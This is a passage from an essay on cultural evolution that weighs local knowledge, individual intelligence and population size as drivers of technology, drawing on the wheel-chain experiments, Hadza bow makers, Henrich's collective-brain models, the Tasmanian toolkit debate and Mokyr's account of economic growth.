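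Franklin's men had two years and every reason to think hard, so their deaths are good evidence that intelligence cannot quickly replace local knowledge. But we can learn little from their deaths about whether the Netsilik understood their own methods. A hunter who feels the shape of a seal's chamber before planning his thrust seems to be reasoning about causes, and Amundsen may have learned the reasons along with the techniques. Pinker could accept this whole account, since he too attributes the Inuit's ability to live in the Arctic much more to parkas, kayaks and harpoons than to genetic changes in their bodies.

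Food taboos in Fiji lead pregnant and breastfeeding women to avoid the marine species most likely to poison them. This reduces a woman's chance of fish poisoning by about 30 per cent during pregnancy and 60 per cent while she is breastfeeding. Boyd and colleagues report that the women agree about what is forbidden but give different explanations for it. If they had learned the reason along with the rule, their explanations should agree too. Still, somebody may once have known the right reason. A woman who fell ill after eating a certain fish could have warned her daughters, and later generations could have kept following the warning after her illness was forgotten. So although the taboos show that a useful rule can survive without its explanation, they don't show that nobody understood the rule when it began.

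Outsiders can also miss reasons that are obvious to the people involved. Mercier and Morin raise this objection to Henrich's manioc example in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*. Tukanoan women in South America spend about a quarter of their day detoxifying manioc root. The laborious early steps, up to and including boiling, remove the bitterness and prevent immediate, violent sickness, so their benefits are easy to notice. The women then let the manioc sit for a few days, which removes a slow-acting residue of cyanide, a benefit that is hard to notice. Mercier and Morin asked Darna Dufour, who did most of the field research, whether the wait also affected the taste. She replied that it gave the bread a sourdough flavour and a texture that the Tukanoans prefer.

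A Tukanoan cook therefore has a sensible reason to wait that has nothing to do with poison. Mercier and Morin acknowledge that people may have acquired the taste only after generations of copying the procedure, and they suggest testing both kinds of bread on people from other cultures. Their objection weakens the claim that people copy blindly, but not the claim that a procedure can protect people who don't know that it does.

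### A wheel that improved faster than its makers' understanding

None of these cases shows whether people's understanding grew as the practice improved. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues, including Boyd, published an experiment that measured both. They built a wheel that rolled down a sloping one-metre track and had four spokes, each with a sliding weight. Students in Lille tried to make the wheel roll as fast as possible by choosing one of 12 positions for each weight.

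Two physical principles determine the wheel's speed. A wheel gains speed more easily when its weights are close to the axle, because this lowers its moment of inertia. It also starts faster when its centre of mass is above the axle and towards the downhill side. These two principles conflict, because shifting the centre of mass requires moving a weight away from the axle.

The students formed 14 chains of five people, and each student had five trials. Everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous person's last two settings and the speeds they produced. Students' pay depended partly on how well the next person did, which gave them a reason to pass on good wheels. On their final trial, the first people in the chains averaged about 124 metres an hour and the fifth about 146. The fastest possible wheel would reach about 154, so the chains achieved roughly 70 per cent of the possible improvement.

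After their trials, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The first students in the chains got an average of 4.6 right, and the fifth got 4.5. Random guessing would have scored about 3.3, because students could also answer "no difference". The students' understanding, as measured by this test, did not improve along the chains, even though the wheels improved considerably.

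In another 14 chains, each student could also write a short theory for the next. Speed rose at about the same rate as before, and understanding again barely changed, though the last people in the chains understood slightly more. Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Of the 56 students who received one, 15 got a theory that covered only inertia, 17 only the centre of mass, 6 both and 18 neither.

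Students who inherited a theory about one principle understood that principle better than students without a theory, but understood the other principle worse. Their trials suggest that the theory limited what they tried. Those who read that the weights should be near the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels, so they had little chance to see what an unbalanced wheel could do. With only two principles, the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. In a technology with many more principles, a theory that directs attention to one of them could reduce understanding overall.

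The students had no theory, but they started with some good intuitions, favouring wheels that were balanced or had their centre of mass in the useful upper-right area. The wheels improved even though these intuitions did not. Boyd told ASU News, in *Can technology improve even though people don't understand what they are doing?*, that intelligence was important for human adaptation, "but it is not enough".

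### Was the wheel too easy, or the test too poor?

Four weights with 12 positions each allow 20,736 settings, and a chain had only 25 trials, so nobody found a fast wheel by trying them all. But moving a weight by one notch usually changes the speed only a little, and the computer reported the speed after every run, so anyone who kept the faster of two wheels would tend to move towards the best settings. A hunter who alters his bow gets much less reliable information, because he may miss for reasons that have nothing to do with the bow.

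Derex and colleagues argued that the wheel's simplicity strengthened their case, since people who fail to understand two principles are unlikely to understand the many that govern a bow. That is reasonable, but a simple wheel is also easier to improve without understanding it. The experiment shows that people can improve a technology they don't understand, but not how far they could improve a more complex one this way.

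The psychologist François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon suspected instead that the test was flawed. They think that cumulative technology depends on technical reasoning, a largely wordless ability to reason about the physical properties of objects and apply what one learns to new situations. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, which reports their replication, points out that "no difference" was always the wrong answer in the original test. Students who expected the three answers to be equally common might have chosen it for a third of the questions and lost those marks regardless of what they knew. This would lower scores all along the chain, so it doesn't by itself explain why they stayed flat, but it could hide a modest rise. The Lyon group rebuilt the wheel, wrote longer tests without the faulty option, and added a control group who never used the wheel.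 This time, understanding rose along the chains as the wheels got faster.

It is still unclear whether understanding improved the wheels or came from working with them. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, note that the Lyon participants who worked with the wheel understood it better than those who did not, even if nobody had passed anything on to them. Understanding may therefore be a by-product of working with wheels. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* reports a further test in which participants received only partial or degraded information. The wheels and the participants' understanding still improved, and the solutions grew more alike, as one would expect if people were using reasoning to fill the gaps. But solutions would also grow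 more alike if people just kept whatever was faster, since only a few settings are close to the best.

Högberg and colleagues repeated the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people and scored each participant's written theory from 0 to 4 for accuracy. The theories improved over the first four places in the chain, and more accurate theories were associated with faster wheels. Scores on the original ten pairs, without the "no difference" option, were not related to wheel speed or to the quality of the theories. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the original test was flawed because participants practised building wheels but then had to compare them.

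If they are right, the flat scores in Lille are much weaker evidence than they first appeared. But the new measure also has a weakness, because participants read the previous person's theory before writing their own. Some may have repeated and polished an explanation that they could not have worked out themselves. In that case, the explanations improved much as the wheels did. Högberg and colleagues also doubt that we can learn much about the Stone Age from any of these experiments. Their participants moved sliders on a screen, and often didn't notice at first that there was a real wheel in front of them.

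Derex and Boyd, in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, reply to Osiurak that they never denied that reasoning plays a role in cumulative culture. They claim only that a technology can improve without its makers understanding it any better. They also think that laboratory experiments hide how much time and effort it takes to work things out. Even if a clever person could design a kayak from driftwood and sealskin, the kayak would be of little use in the Arctic without warm clothes, harpoons and much else, and nobody has the time and energy to invent all of these.

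The two sides are now closer than the names of their theories suggest. *Beyond social learning* (Singh, Acerbi and colleagues, 2021), which Derex co-wrote, argues that the field's focus on social learning has distracted it from other causes of cumulative culture, including innovation and guided variation.

Researchers still don't agree on what "causal understanding" means. Someone who has only noticed that wheels go faster with their weights near the axle would answer many test questions the same way as someone who grasps the unseen forces responsible. Heyes, in *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, criticises Osiurak and colleagues for not making clear how technical reasoning differs from reasoning in general. She also suggests that people may acquire technical reasoning from their culture, as they acquire literacy. Children in Vanuatu, for instance, copy useless steps more faithfully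 than children in the United States. If Heyes is right, some of what looks like individual intelligence is a skill that earlier generations developed and taught. Dick's principle treats knowledge and intelligence as a single driving force, and separating their contributions would then be even harder.

### What Hadza bow makers know

The Lille students were playing for a few euros and the Gothenburg participants for a cinema ticket, but the Hadza of north-central Tanzania rely on their bows for most of their meat. More than 95 per cent of Hadza men own a bow, and boys begin imitating their elders' bow making as early as age three.

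Jacob Harris and Brian Wood, working with Boyd, lived among the Hadza for several months and interviewed 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps. They asked, for example, whether an arrow would fly faster, slower or at the same speed if the bow took more strength to draw, or if the string sat farther from the inside of the bow (ASU News, *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies*, 2021). Harris and his colleagues then compared the answers with the findings of engineers and experimenters.

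The bow makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others, and custom seemed to determine some of their design choices. Older men did not understand bows better than younger ones, and there was no evidence that some individuals knew significantly more than the rest. The age result fits poorly with the Lyon finding that working with a device improves people's understanding of it. Perhaps the men learn most of what they can from practice before the age of 15, or perhaps people learn less from working with a bow, which has many interacting parts, than from working with a wheel.

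A bow maker may know more than he can say in an interview. If technical reasoning is largely wordless, he might feel that a limb is too stiff without being able to explain how stiffness affects the arrow. The researchers also did not watch anyone improve the design. They showed that people with partial understanding can make excellent bows and pass on the craft, which is easier than developing the bow. Harris says that the two models are not mutually exclusive, so he does not treat the result as settling the debate in favor of the cultural niche. He also says that some features of Hadza bows and arrows are more likely than others to depend on causal knowledge.

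The study does make it risky to infer from prehistoric tools what their makers understood. *Causal Cognition, Force Dynamics and Early Hunting Technologies* argues that humans became inventors of tools because they learned to reason about causes across space and time. It treats energy-storing hunting weapons and chemical substances as signs of advanced reasoning, and notes that evidence of bow hunting in Africa appears about 60,000 years ago. The first bow makers may well have reasoned this way, but a later bow could have come from someone who understood no more than a Hadza bow maker does, and perhaps less. In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich add that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of some animals with little intelligence and no culture. In their view, people stand out for how quickly they develop new artefacts.

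### Which technologies need a theory

People can improve a technology they only partly understand if they can tell good results from bad ones. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of laboratory work, concludes that selective copying of successful solutions can be enough. Such copying works for a canoe that leaks or a bow that shoots farther, but works badly for a food that harms people ten years later, unless something they can notice, such as the taste of the bread, is correlated with safety.

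Trial and error also works better when a partly correct design partly works. Suppose a device has 20 parts, each with a right and a wrong setting. If every correct part improves the device a little, a maker can change one part at a time, keep the changes that help, and finish in about 20 trials. If the device does nothing until all 20 parts are right, a failed trial doesn't show which parts are wrong, and there are 2 to the power 20 combinations to search, or just over a million. A theory helps most in the second case, because it can rule out nearly all of these combinations before anyone builds them.

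Making even a simple tool may require some reasoning. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* describes an experiment in which people made baskets, and concludes that thinking about cause and effect helped beginners plan their first ones. People can also work out how to make a simple tool by examining a finished one, but this is much less plausible when the object doesn't show how it was made.

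Understanding matters more when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people who copy a technique without its reasons can keep succeeding while their situation stays the same, but will often need to know why it works in order to adapt it. A reader's comment beneath Mercier and Morin's essay quotes another example involving manioc, from the physician Hans Rosling, who was working in Mozambique in 1981 when a paralytic disease broke out. Everyone knew that the local manioc needed three days of processing, but no one had heard of anybody being poisoned. That year the harvest was terrible and the government was paying record prices for processed manioc. Farmers sold theirs, came home hungry and ate the roots straight from the fields. They might have done so even if they had understood the danger, but people break a rule more easily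 when they have never seen what it prevents.

Whether people must understand how a vaccine works to develop it depends on the vaccine. Edward Jenner vaccinated a boy against smallpox in 1796, decades before scientists established that germs cause disease. Dairy workers had already noticed that people who caught cowpox, a mild relative of smallpox, seemed to escape smallpox, and cowpox did give protection. Most infections have no mild relative that protects against them. The makers of the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 started from the virus's genetic sequence, and had to know which of its proteins to use and how human cells would produce it. Without that theory, trial and error would have had almost no chance of producing the same vaccine.

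Microchips are even more like the device with 20 parts. Their transistors depend on how electrons behave in silicon containing tiny, controlled amounts of other elements, and a nearly finished chip with a missing layer of wiring may compute nothing. Engineers still improve chip manufacturing by trial and error, but they use physics to narrow the range of what they try. No engineer has to understand the whole chip, as long as specialists who understand different parts can combine their work.

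In technology, if knowledge includes useful procedures that nobody can explain, every lasting improvement to a tool adds to knowledge. The part of Dick's driver claim about knowledge is therefore close to true by definition. The part about intelligence is a stronger claim, and it fits microchips much better than bows. But even a chip designer learned the physics from teachers and textbooks and could not have worked it out alone, just as Franklin's men could not have worked out how to hunt seals.

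## Individual ability, population size and the growth of knowledge

A chip designer relies on physics that thousands of people worked out and passed on. The growth of knowledge may therefore depend less on how clever each person is than on how many people take part and how much they learn from one another. On this view, a population of connected learners, called a collective brain, produces and stores knowledge.

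Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, argue that an innovation doesn't need a heroic genius, just as a thought doesn't need one particular neuron. They attribute new ideas to lucky accidents, small improvements and combinations of existing ideas. At least 22 people had invented incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan made theirs a commercial success. Darwin and Wallace independently developed the theory of natural selection after reading the same essays by Thomas Malthus and travelling widely among islands.

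Such coincidences suggest that no particular genius was indispensable. They don't show that a less intelligent population would have made the same discoveries, since Malthus had many readers and only two of them developed the theory of natural selection. Muthukrishna and Henrich raise this difficulty themselves, and admit that they rely on examples because nobody has systematically studied a random set of innovations.

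### Geniuses and butterflies

Henrich illustrates the idea with a thought experiment in *The Secret of Our Success*, which the essay *Book Review* quotes. A genius works out a certain invention in one lifetime out of ten, and a butterfly in one out of a thousand. But each genius has only one friend to learn from, while each butterfly has ten. Learners copy the invention half the time from a friend who has it. Henrich concludes that about 18 per cent of the geniuses end up with the invention, compared with 99.9 per cent of the butterflies.

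We can derive these figures by asking who goes without. Let *p* be the chance of inventing the thing alone, *k* the number of friends, and *q* the share of the population that has the invention once this share has stopped changing. A friend has it with probability *q* and passes it on half the time, so each friend fails to supply it with probability 1 − *q*/2. A person goes without only if their own efforts and all their friends fail, which gives

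*q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*/2)ᵏ

For the geniuses, this reduces to *q* = 0.1 + 0.45*q*, so *q* is 0.1/0.55, or 18 per cent. A little over half of the geniuses who have the invention worked it out themselves. For the butterflies, *q* is 99.9 per cent, because when nearly everyone has the invention, each friend fails to pass it on about half the time, and all ten fail only about once in a thousand times.

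The butterflies do so well because each one who has the invention passes it on to about five others at first. Each genius passes it on to half a person on average, so chains of copying among geniuses soon die out. If everyone starts with only what they can invent alone and then learns from others in rounds, the butterflies trail until the fourth round, when 52 per cent of them have the invention and the geniuses are still at 18 per cent.

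The result depends heavily on the numbers, as the same equation shows when we change them:

| Assumption | Geniuses with the invention | Butterflies with the invention |
|---|---|---|
| Henrich's numbers | 18% | 99.9% |
| Each genius has two friends | 48% | 99.9% |
| Each genius has three friends | 81% | 99.9% |
| Copying works one time in ten | 11% | 5% |
| Copying works one time in twenty | 10% | 0.2% |

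Giving each genius a second friend more than doubles the share of geniuses who have the idea, which supports Henrich's point that being social is an advantage. But when an idea is difficult to copy, it is more common among the geniuses than in the more social group, because most people who have it must have worked it out for themselves.

The equation also assumes a population so large that somebody is always inventing the thing. A band of 50 butterflies has only a 5 per cent chance of inventing it in a lifetime, compared with more than 99 per cent for a band of 50 geniuses. Connections only spread what somebody has already discovered, so they can make up for low intelligence. But if no butterfly could ever invent the thing, having ten friends each would not help.

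### How many learners a skill needs

In this thought experiment, people either have the invention or they don't, but most skills come in degrees. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) models a skill, such as making nets, in which learners can do better or worse than the person they copy.

In each generation, *N* learners try to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse, and the most common result is a skill α below the model's. The results also vary, because learners notice different things, make different mistakes and try different experiments. The spread of their results is β, and a few lucky ones surpass their model. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. The best of *N* results then lies on average β(ε + ln *N*) above the most common one, where ln is the natural logarithm and ε is a constant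 of about 0.577. This best learner becomes the next generation's model, so the average skill, *z̄*, changes in each generation by

Δ*z̄* = −α + β(ε + ln *N*)

Skill grows only if the gain from having many learners exceeds the loss in copying, which requires *N* to be greater than e^(α/β − ε). If α is 8 and β is 1, skill grows with more than about 1,670 learners and declines with fewer. If people copy slightly better, so that α is 7, the threshold falls to about 620 learners. If α stays at 8 but β rises to 1.2, it falls to about 440.

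Small gains in learning ability can therefore affect skill as much as large increases in population. Population enters only through its logarithm, so doubling the number of learners adds just 0.69β to the change in skill. In this example, reducing α from 8 to 7.3 would do the same. A tenfold increase in population has the same effect as reducing α from 8 to 5.7.

Higher intelligence could reduce α by helping learners reconstruct what an expert is doing. Muthukrishna and Henrich note that clearer language, better teaching, a longer childhood or a simpler design could also reduce it. But if cleverer learners also all reached the same conclusion, β would fall too. With α at 7 and β at 0.8, skill grows only with more than about 3,500 learners, twice the original threshold. Exact copying, as with a computer file, makes both α and β zero, so skill neither falls nor rises.

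Henrich assumed that people everywhere have the same mental abilities, because he wanted to explain differences between human populations. So his model doesn't imply that population matters more than ability. In a comparison between species, or between people and machines, α and β could matter more than *N*.

### Choosing whom to copy and improving the copy

Henrich built his model on the Price equation, which splits any change in an average into two parts:

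Δ*z̄* = Cov(*f*, *z*) + E(*f*Δ*z*)

Here *z* is a person's skill, *f* is how often learners copy that person relative to the average, and Δ*z* is the copiers' skill minus the skill of the person they copied. The covariance, Cov(*f*, *z*), measures the effect of selection and is positive when learners favour skilled people. The expectation, E(*f*Δ*z*), is the average gain or loss in skill during learning.

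Suppose three canoe builders have skills of 2, 4 and 9, an average of 5, and all three of their apprentices copy the best builder. If they copy perfectly, selection alone raises the average by 4, to 9. If they fall short of the best builder by 3 on average, the new average is 6, still one point higher than before. If they improve on the best builder's design by 1 on average, the new average is 10.

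Guided variation belongs to the learning part, E(*f*Δ*z*), because learners deliberately improve what they have copied. In Henrich's model, the selection part equals β ln *N* and the learning part equals −α + εβ, so the number of learners affects skill only through selection. If learners on average improved what they copied, the learning part would be positive, and skill would grow however few people there were.

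Henrich accepts that this can happen with simple skills. He doubts that it happens often with bows, kayaks or medicinal plants, because people will have made the obvious improvements within a few generations, leaving only the hard ones. He bases this view on the ethnographic record and on his time among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon. It is reasonable for foragers and small-scale farmers, but less convincing for engineers, who can measure small differences and use theory to find improvements that experience alone would not suggest.

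### What happened in Tasmania

Henrich developed the model to explain why the people of Tasmania had so few tools. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, boomerangs, several kinds of net and sewn-bark canoes.

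The Tasmanians' tools and diet had changed over time. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record soon after that. Fish bones disappear about 3,800 years ago, and Europeans later reported that Tasmanians were disgusted by the idea of eating fish. Stone tools, meanwhile, became somewhat finer.

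Henrich argues that isolation left Tasmania with too few learners to maintain the more difficult skills. He starts with an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians, subtracts children and older people, and allows for the division of work between men and women, which leaves about 800 learners for a given skill. In the example above, a skill with α at 8 would improve by 0.87 per generation with 4,000 learners and decline by 0.74 with 800. A simpler skill, with α at 7, would still improve with 800 learners, but more slowly. This would fit the evidence that stone tools became finer while bone tools disappeared. But Henrich had no measurements of α or β for any Tasmanian tool, so he could not show that 800 was too few.

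Other archaeologists have proposed that the Tasmanians gave up fishing and warm clothing because these were no longer worth the effort in their climate. Henrich replies that the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego lived in a similar or colder climate and, like the Tasmanians, hunted seals and gathered shellfish. Yet they fished, sewed capes and leggings, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north. This makes climate an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern, though two peoples are too few to show that population was the reason.

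Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, deny that there is a pattern to explain. They say bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Afterwards the Tasmanians still wove baskets, built seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, and mined ochre. If isolation destroyed the most difficult skills first, those skills should have disappeared before the making of bone points did.

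This is a serious objection, but it treats each tool separately. Judging by studies of wear on similar tools, some of the lost bone tools were probably used to make cold-weather clothes, so a tool that was easy to make may have disappeared along with a difficult craft. The evidence for fishing is also uncertain, since one archaeologist has suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich answers that if the Tasmanians never fished, that would be as puzzling as if they had stopped, given how much their neighbours fished.

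No one in this dispute suggests that the Tasmanians became less intelligent. If Henrich is right, a people can lose knowledge while its intelligence stays the same, as the Polar Inuit did. But comparing equally intelligent peoples cannot measure how much intelligence contributes to the growth of knowledge.

### Whom learners really copy

Vaesen and colleagues also object to the assumption that everybody copies the most skilled person. Field studies often find that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where learners copy only their parents, or only what most people do, skill does not depend on population size.

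Henrich had already considered a mixture in which a share *s* of learners copies the best person and the rest copy their parents. His equation then becomes Δ*z̄* = *s*[−α + β(ε + ln *N*)]. Change is slower, but the number of learners at which decline turns into growth is the same. This assumes that children lose nothing on average when they copy their parents. If they lose as much as other learners do, the required population rises, but at most by a factor of 1/*s*, because the *sN* learners who copy the best person still produce lucky successes.

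So the population effect holds as long as some people seek out experts. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a 2016 reply by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, argues that people typically learn the basics at home and later turn to someone better if they meet one. The Aka of central Africa, for example, told researchers that they had learned most skills from their parents, but boys and young men learned to hunt elephants from great elephant hunters.

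The reply also cites a rare attempt to measure α and β outside the laboratory. In Tonga, the anthropologist Adrian Bell studied women learning an unfamiliar weaving technique. Their skill levels followed the lopsided curve that Henrich had assumed, and the estimates suggested that the skill could decline if the instructors were not good enough. Tongans had lost this technique after European contact and were reconstructing it from a museum specimen. The study shows that such losses are plausible, but contact changed so much in Tonga that a shortage of learners may not have caused this one.

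Population size might also matter for reasons that don't depend on anyone being able to identify and copy the best craftsman. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* (2023) points out that a large group contains more inventors, and that a tool is less likely to disappear by chance when more people know how to make it.

### Islands and foragers

Islands are a good place to test the idea because the sea limits how much people learn from neighbours. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific island peoples around the time of early European contact. They scored each tool by its number of working parts, so a stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1 and a baited crab trap scored 16. Smaller populations had fewer kinds of tools, and their tools were simpler.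 According to Muthukrishna and Henrich, islands with more contact with other islands also had more tools.

Ten cases is a small sample, and causation could partly run the other way, since better fishing tools can feed more people. Vaesen and colleagues add that larger societies have more specialists. A specialist can spend years on a difficult craft, so specialization could produce more complex tools even though fewer people learn each craft. Kline and Boyd did not control for specialization.

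Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found a similar pattern among 40 farming and herding groups, with the larger groups having more kinds of food-getting tools and more complex ones. Among hunter-gatherers in North America, however, a study summarized in *Tool use as adaptation* found that the risk of running out of food predicted toolkits better than population size did. People who may starve if a hunt fails have good reason to make specialized gear, whatever the size of their group. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation, and only two of them supported population size.

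Henrich and colleagues dispute this count, saying that it includes several studies of the same or very similar data and one that tested nothing. Their main objection is that *N* should be the number of people who share information, which may be much larger than a band or a language group. A census of a well-connected group is therefore a poor measure of *N*. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* (2023) gives this some support. In its simulations, exchange between distant camps could preserve useful practices even in small populations, provided that camps adopted practices at least as fast as they lost them.

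The distinction is sound, but it makes the theory harder to test. If researchers measure contact only after headcount has failed to predict toolkits, they can explain away any failure. Kline and Boyd made contact part of their test, and later studies would have to do the same.

It also matters what "complex" means. Henrich's model concerns skills that are difficult to learn, whereas the tests mostly count tools and their parts. The economist Herbert Simon defined complexity by how much the parts of a thing depend on one another. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) found that population size has a much smaller effect in the models under Simon's definition. A plausible reason is that trial and error works badly on things whose parts depend heavily on one another, such as microchips, so extra learners help less.

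### Group size in the laboratory

Experimenters can control who learns from whom, but their results conflict. *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) describes an experiment in which people learned to tie climbing knots or to reproduce a picture with editing software, and then taught the next "generation". Some learners could learn from several teachers and others from fewer. After ten generations, the worst performer in the groups with more teachers did better than the best performer in the groups with fewer. Both conditions included naturally gifted people, so access to more teachers mattered more in this experiment than ordinary differences in talent.

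In another experiment, by Derex and others, groups could make either a simple tool that brought a small reward or a complex one that brought a larger reward. Small groups were much more likely to end up with only the simple tool and to lose the complex one for good.

Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, found the reverse with paper planes. Their 543 students either practised alone, building eight planes each, or formed chains of eight generations in which each person built one plane after seeing one, two or four planes from the generation before. Over the eight generations, flight distance rose by 1.2 metres when students saw one plane and by 0.2 metres when they saw two, but fell by 0.2 metres when they saw four. Students who practised alone improved by 1.4 metres.

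The larger groups did produce more varied planes, and their best early ones flew farther, so they had what they needed to improve. Fay and colleagues suspect that four planes were too many to keep in mind. Students in every condition copied the better planes more closely, but they copied less accurately overall when they saw more planes. In the knot and picture experiments, by contrast, learners could see how well each teacher had done and mostly studied one.

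These results are compatible if a larger population helps only people who can find the best example without studying all the others. Prestige might help them find it. In *Reply to Martens*, Fay and colleagues call this plausible but say they did not test it. Paper planes are also simple enough for one person to improve by practice, so they are a weak test of how people accumulate knowledge that nobody could develop alone.

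Too much contact can also do harm. Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that when everyone quickly learns of the leading solution, a population may stop exploring others that would have turned out better. Electric cars, for example, were more than a third of the cars manufactured in the United States in 1900, but they largely vanished from American roads for a century after Henry Ford introduced the cheaper, longer-range Model T in 1908. In an experiment by Derex and Boyd, groups divided into partly separate subgroups could outperform fully connected groups.

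Henrich and Muthukrishna also cite evidence from outside the laboratory, in research on American patents. In the two decades after the railway reached a county, patents per person there doubled. After a 1924 law restricted immigration from eastern and southern Europe, patenting by native-born Americans fell by 62 per cent in the fields where immigrants from eastern Europe had been active. Native-born Americans are unlikely to have suddenly become less able. But railways brought customers and money as well as ideas, and the law kept out talented scientists as well as reduced the variety of people Americans could learn from. The patent figures are therefore consistent with the idea of a collective brain, but they don't separate the effect of connections from that of individual ability.

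### Culture that makes people more intelligent

People's intelligence contributes to culture, and culture in turn changes how well they solve problems. Average IQ scores have risen by about three points per decade since psychologists introduced the tests, a trend known as the Flynn effect. The largest gains came in countries that had recently modernized. Scores rose strongly even on Raven's Matrices, a test of completing abstract patterns that psychologists had thought was free of cultural influence.

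Schooling is probably one reason. When Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, researchers estimated that each additional year increased IQ by 3.7 points. Among the Tsimane, who forage and farm in the Bolivian Amazon, older children scored much higher than younger ones in villages with schools, but age made almost no difference in villages without them. The villages may have differed in other ways, as Muthukrishna and Henrich acknowledge, but the Norwegian result is harder to explain without an effect of schooling.

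Number systems are an older example. Some societies traditionally counted "one, two, three, many", while others counted on parts of the body up to 10, 12, 17 or 28. Written numerals with a zero and place values, which developed largely in India, let a schoolchild do sums that very clever people could not have done without them. The child has learned a procedure, which is knowledge, but can use it on problems that nobody has solved before, so past a certain point it is hard to separate the knowledge from the intelligence.

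Muthukrishna and Henrich conclude that IQ measures how much of a society's useful know-how a person has acquired, rather than a general ability independent of culture. They point out that the rise in IQ scores, taken at face value, would make many people in earlier generations barely able to function. At three points per decade, an average person of a century ago would score about 70 by today's standards, low enough to suggest an intellectual disability. Those people ran farms, railways and governments, so the gains must lie mostly in particular skills that schools and modern work encourage, such as abstract classification. Other skills may suffer, as children who attend school often end up worse at finding their way through forests and deserts than children who grow up travelling in them.

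Either reading of the scores is a problem for Dick's claim that intelligence drives culture. If people have mainly become better at tests, knowledge grew enormously during the twentieth century without much change in intelligence. If they have become better at solving new problems, societies have already raised their intelligence without changing the brain, through schools, books and numerals that earlier culture had produced. Intelligence would then be both a result and a cause of cultural change.

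Larger brains may also have evolved mainly because they could hold more of the useful knowledge that others already had, a view that Muthukrishna and Henrich favour. Intelligence still mattered in their simulations, because cumulative culture was more likely to begin among ancestors who were good at learning alone and so had something worth copying. But *When does cultural transmission favour or instead substitute for general intelligence?* (2017) points to a paradox, since people who can copy have less need to think for themselves. Henrich and Muthukrishna say that human brains stopped getting larger roughly 200,000 years ago and have shrunk over the last 20,000 years, a period that includes the beginnings of farming, writing and science. They suggest that specialization may have reduced how much each person needed to know.

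Even if knowledge and intelligence increase each other, calling intelligence the "central driving force" could still mean that culture would change far less without it than without anything else. Whether that is true in the genius and butterfly example depends on how easily ideas spread. When copying is easy, having another friend or two helps more than a large increase in inventiveness, but when copying usually fails, most people have only what they can work out themselves, so intelligence matters most.

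## Whether knowledge and reason also steer institutions and values

Dick's principle covers laws, customs and values as well as tools. The strongest evidence that knowledge can transform a whole society comes from the economic historian Joel Mokyr. He received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for explaining how economic growth became continuous about 200 years ago.

Average income in Britain and Sweden rose and fell between the early fourteenth and early eighteenth centuries but hardly grew overall, despite important inventions such as the printing press. Since the early nineteenth century it has grown by about 1.5 per cent a year, which doubles it every 47 years. According to the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), Mokyr attributes the change to a new connection between prescriptive knowledge (how to make something work) and propositional knowledge (why it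 works). Before then, craftsmen had recipes and scholars had theories, but neither learned much from the other. Inventors who didn't know why things worked couldn't tell which ideas were hopeless, so some tried to build perpetual-motion machines or turn other metals into gold.

In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, scientists began to insist on precise measurements, controlled experiments and reproducible results, and their findings became more useful to people who made things. Discoveries about atmospheric pressure and vacuums helped engineers improve the steam engine, and steelmaking advanced once people understood how oxygen removes carbon from molten pig iron. Some famous inventions of the period did not rely on scientific theory. According to Econlib, James Hargreaves developed the spinning jenny by tinkering with its mechanism. People had always invented things this way, but in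 Mokyr's account, one invention could keep leading to the next only if they knew why things worked.

Mokyr does not think knowledge was enough. Britain also had many artisans and engineers who could turn a drawing into a working machine. New technology also hurts some people, who often try to block it. Parliament made blocking it harder by giving interest groups a place to bargain and leaving the privileged fewer ways to veto change. Sometimes an explanation can reduce resistance. In the nineteenth century, the Hungarian physician Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer mothers died when hospital staff washed their hands, but he could not say why. His colleagues might have listened sooner if he had been able to show them the bacteria.

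### Who subscribed to the Encyclopédie

Schooling predicts economic growth well today, yet it seems to have mattered little during the Industrial Revolution. Britain industrialised first, but only 11 per cent of its children were enrolled in primary school as late as 1855. Scandinavia, where everybody could read by 1800, fell behind. Mokyr argues that industry depended on a small minority with unusual technical knowledge, which doesn't show up in average levels of schooling.

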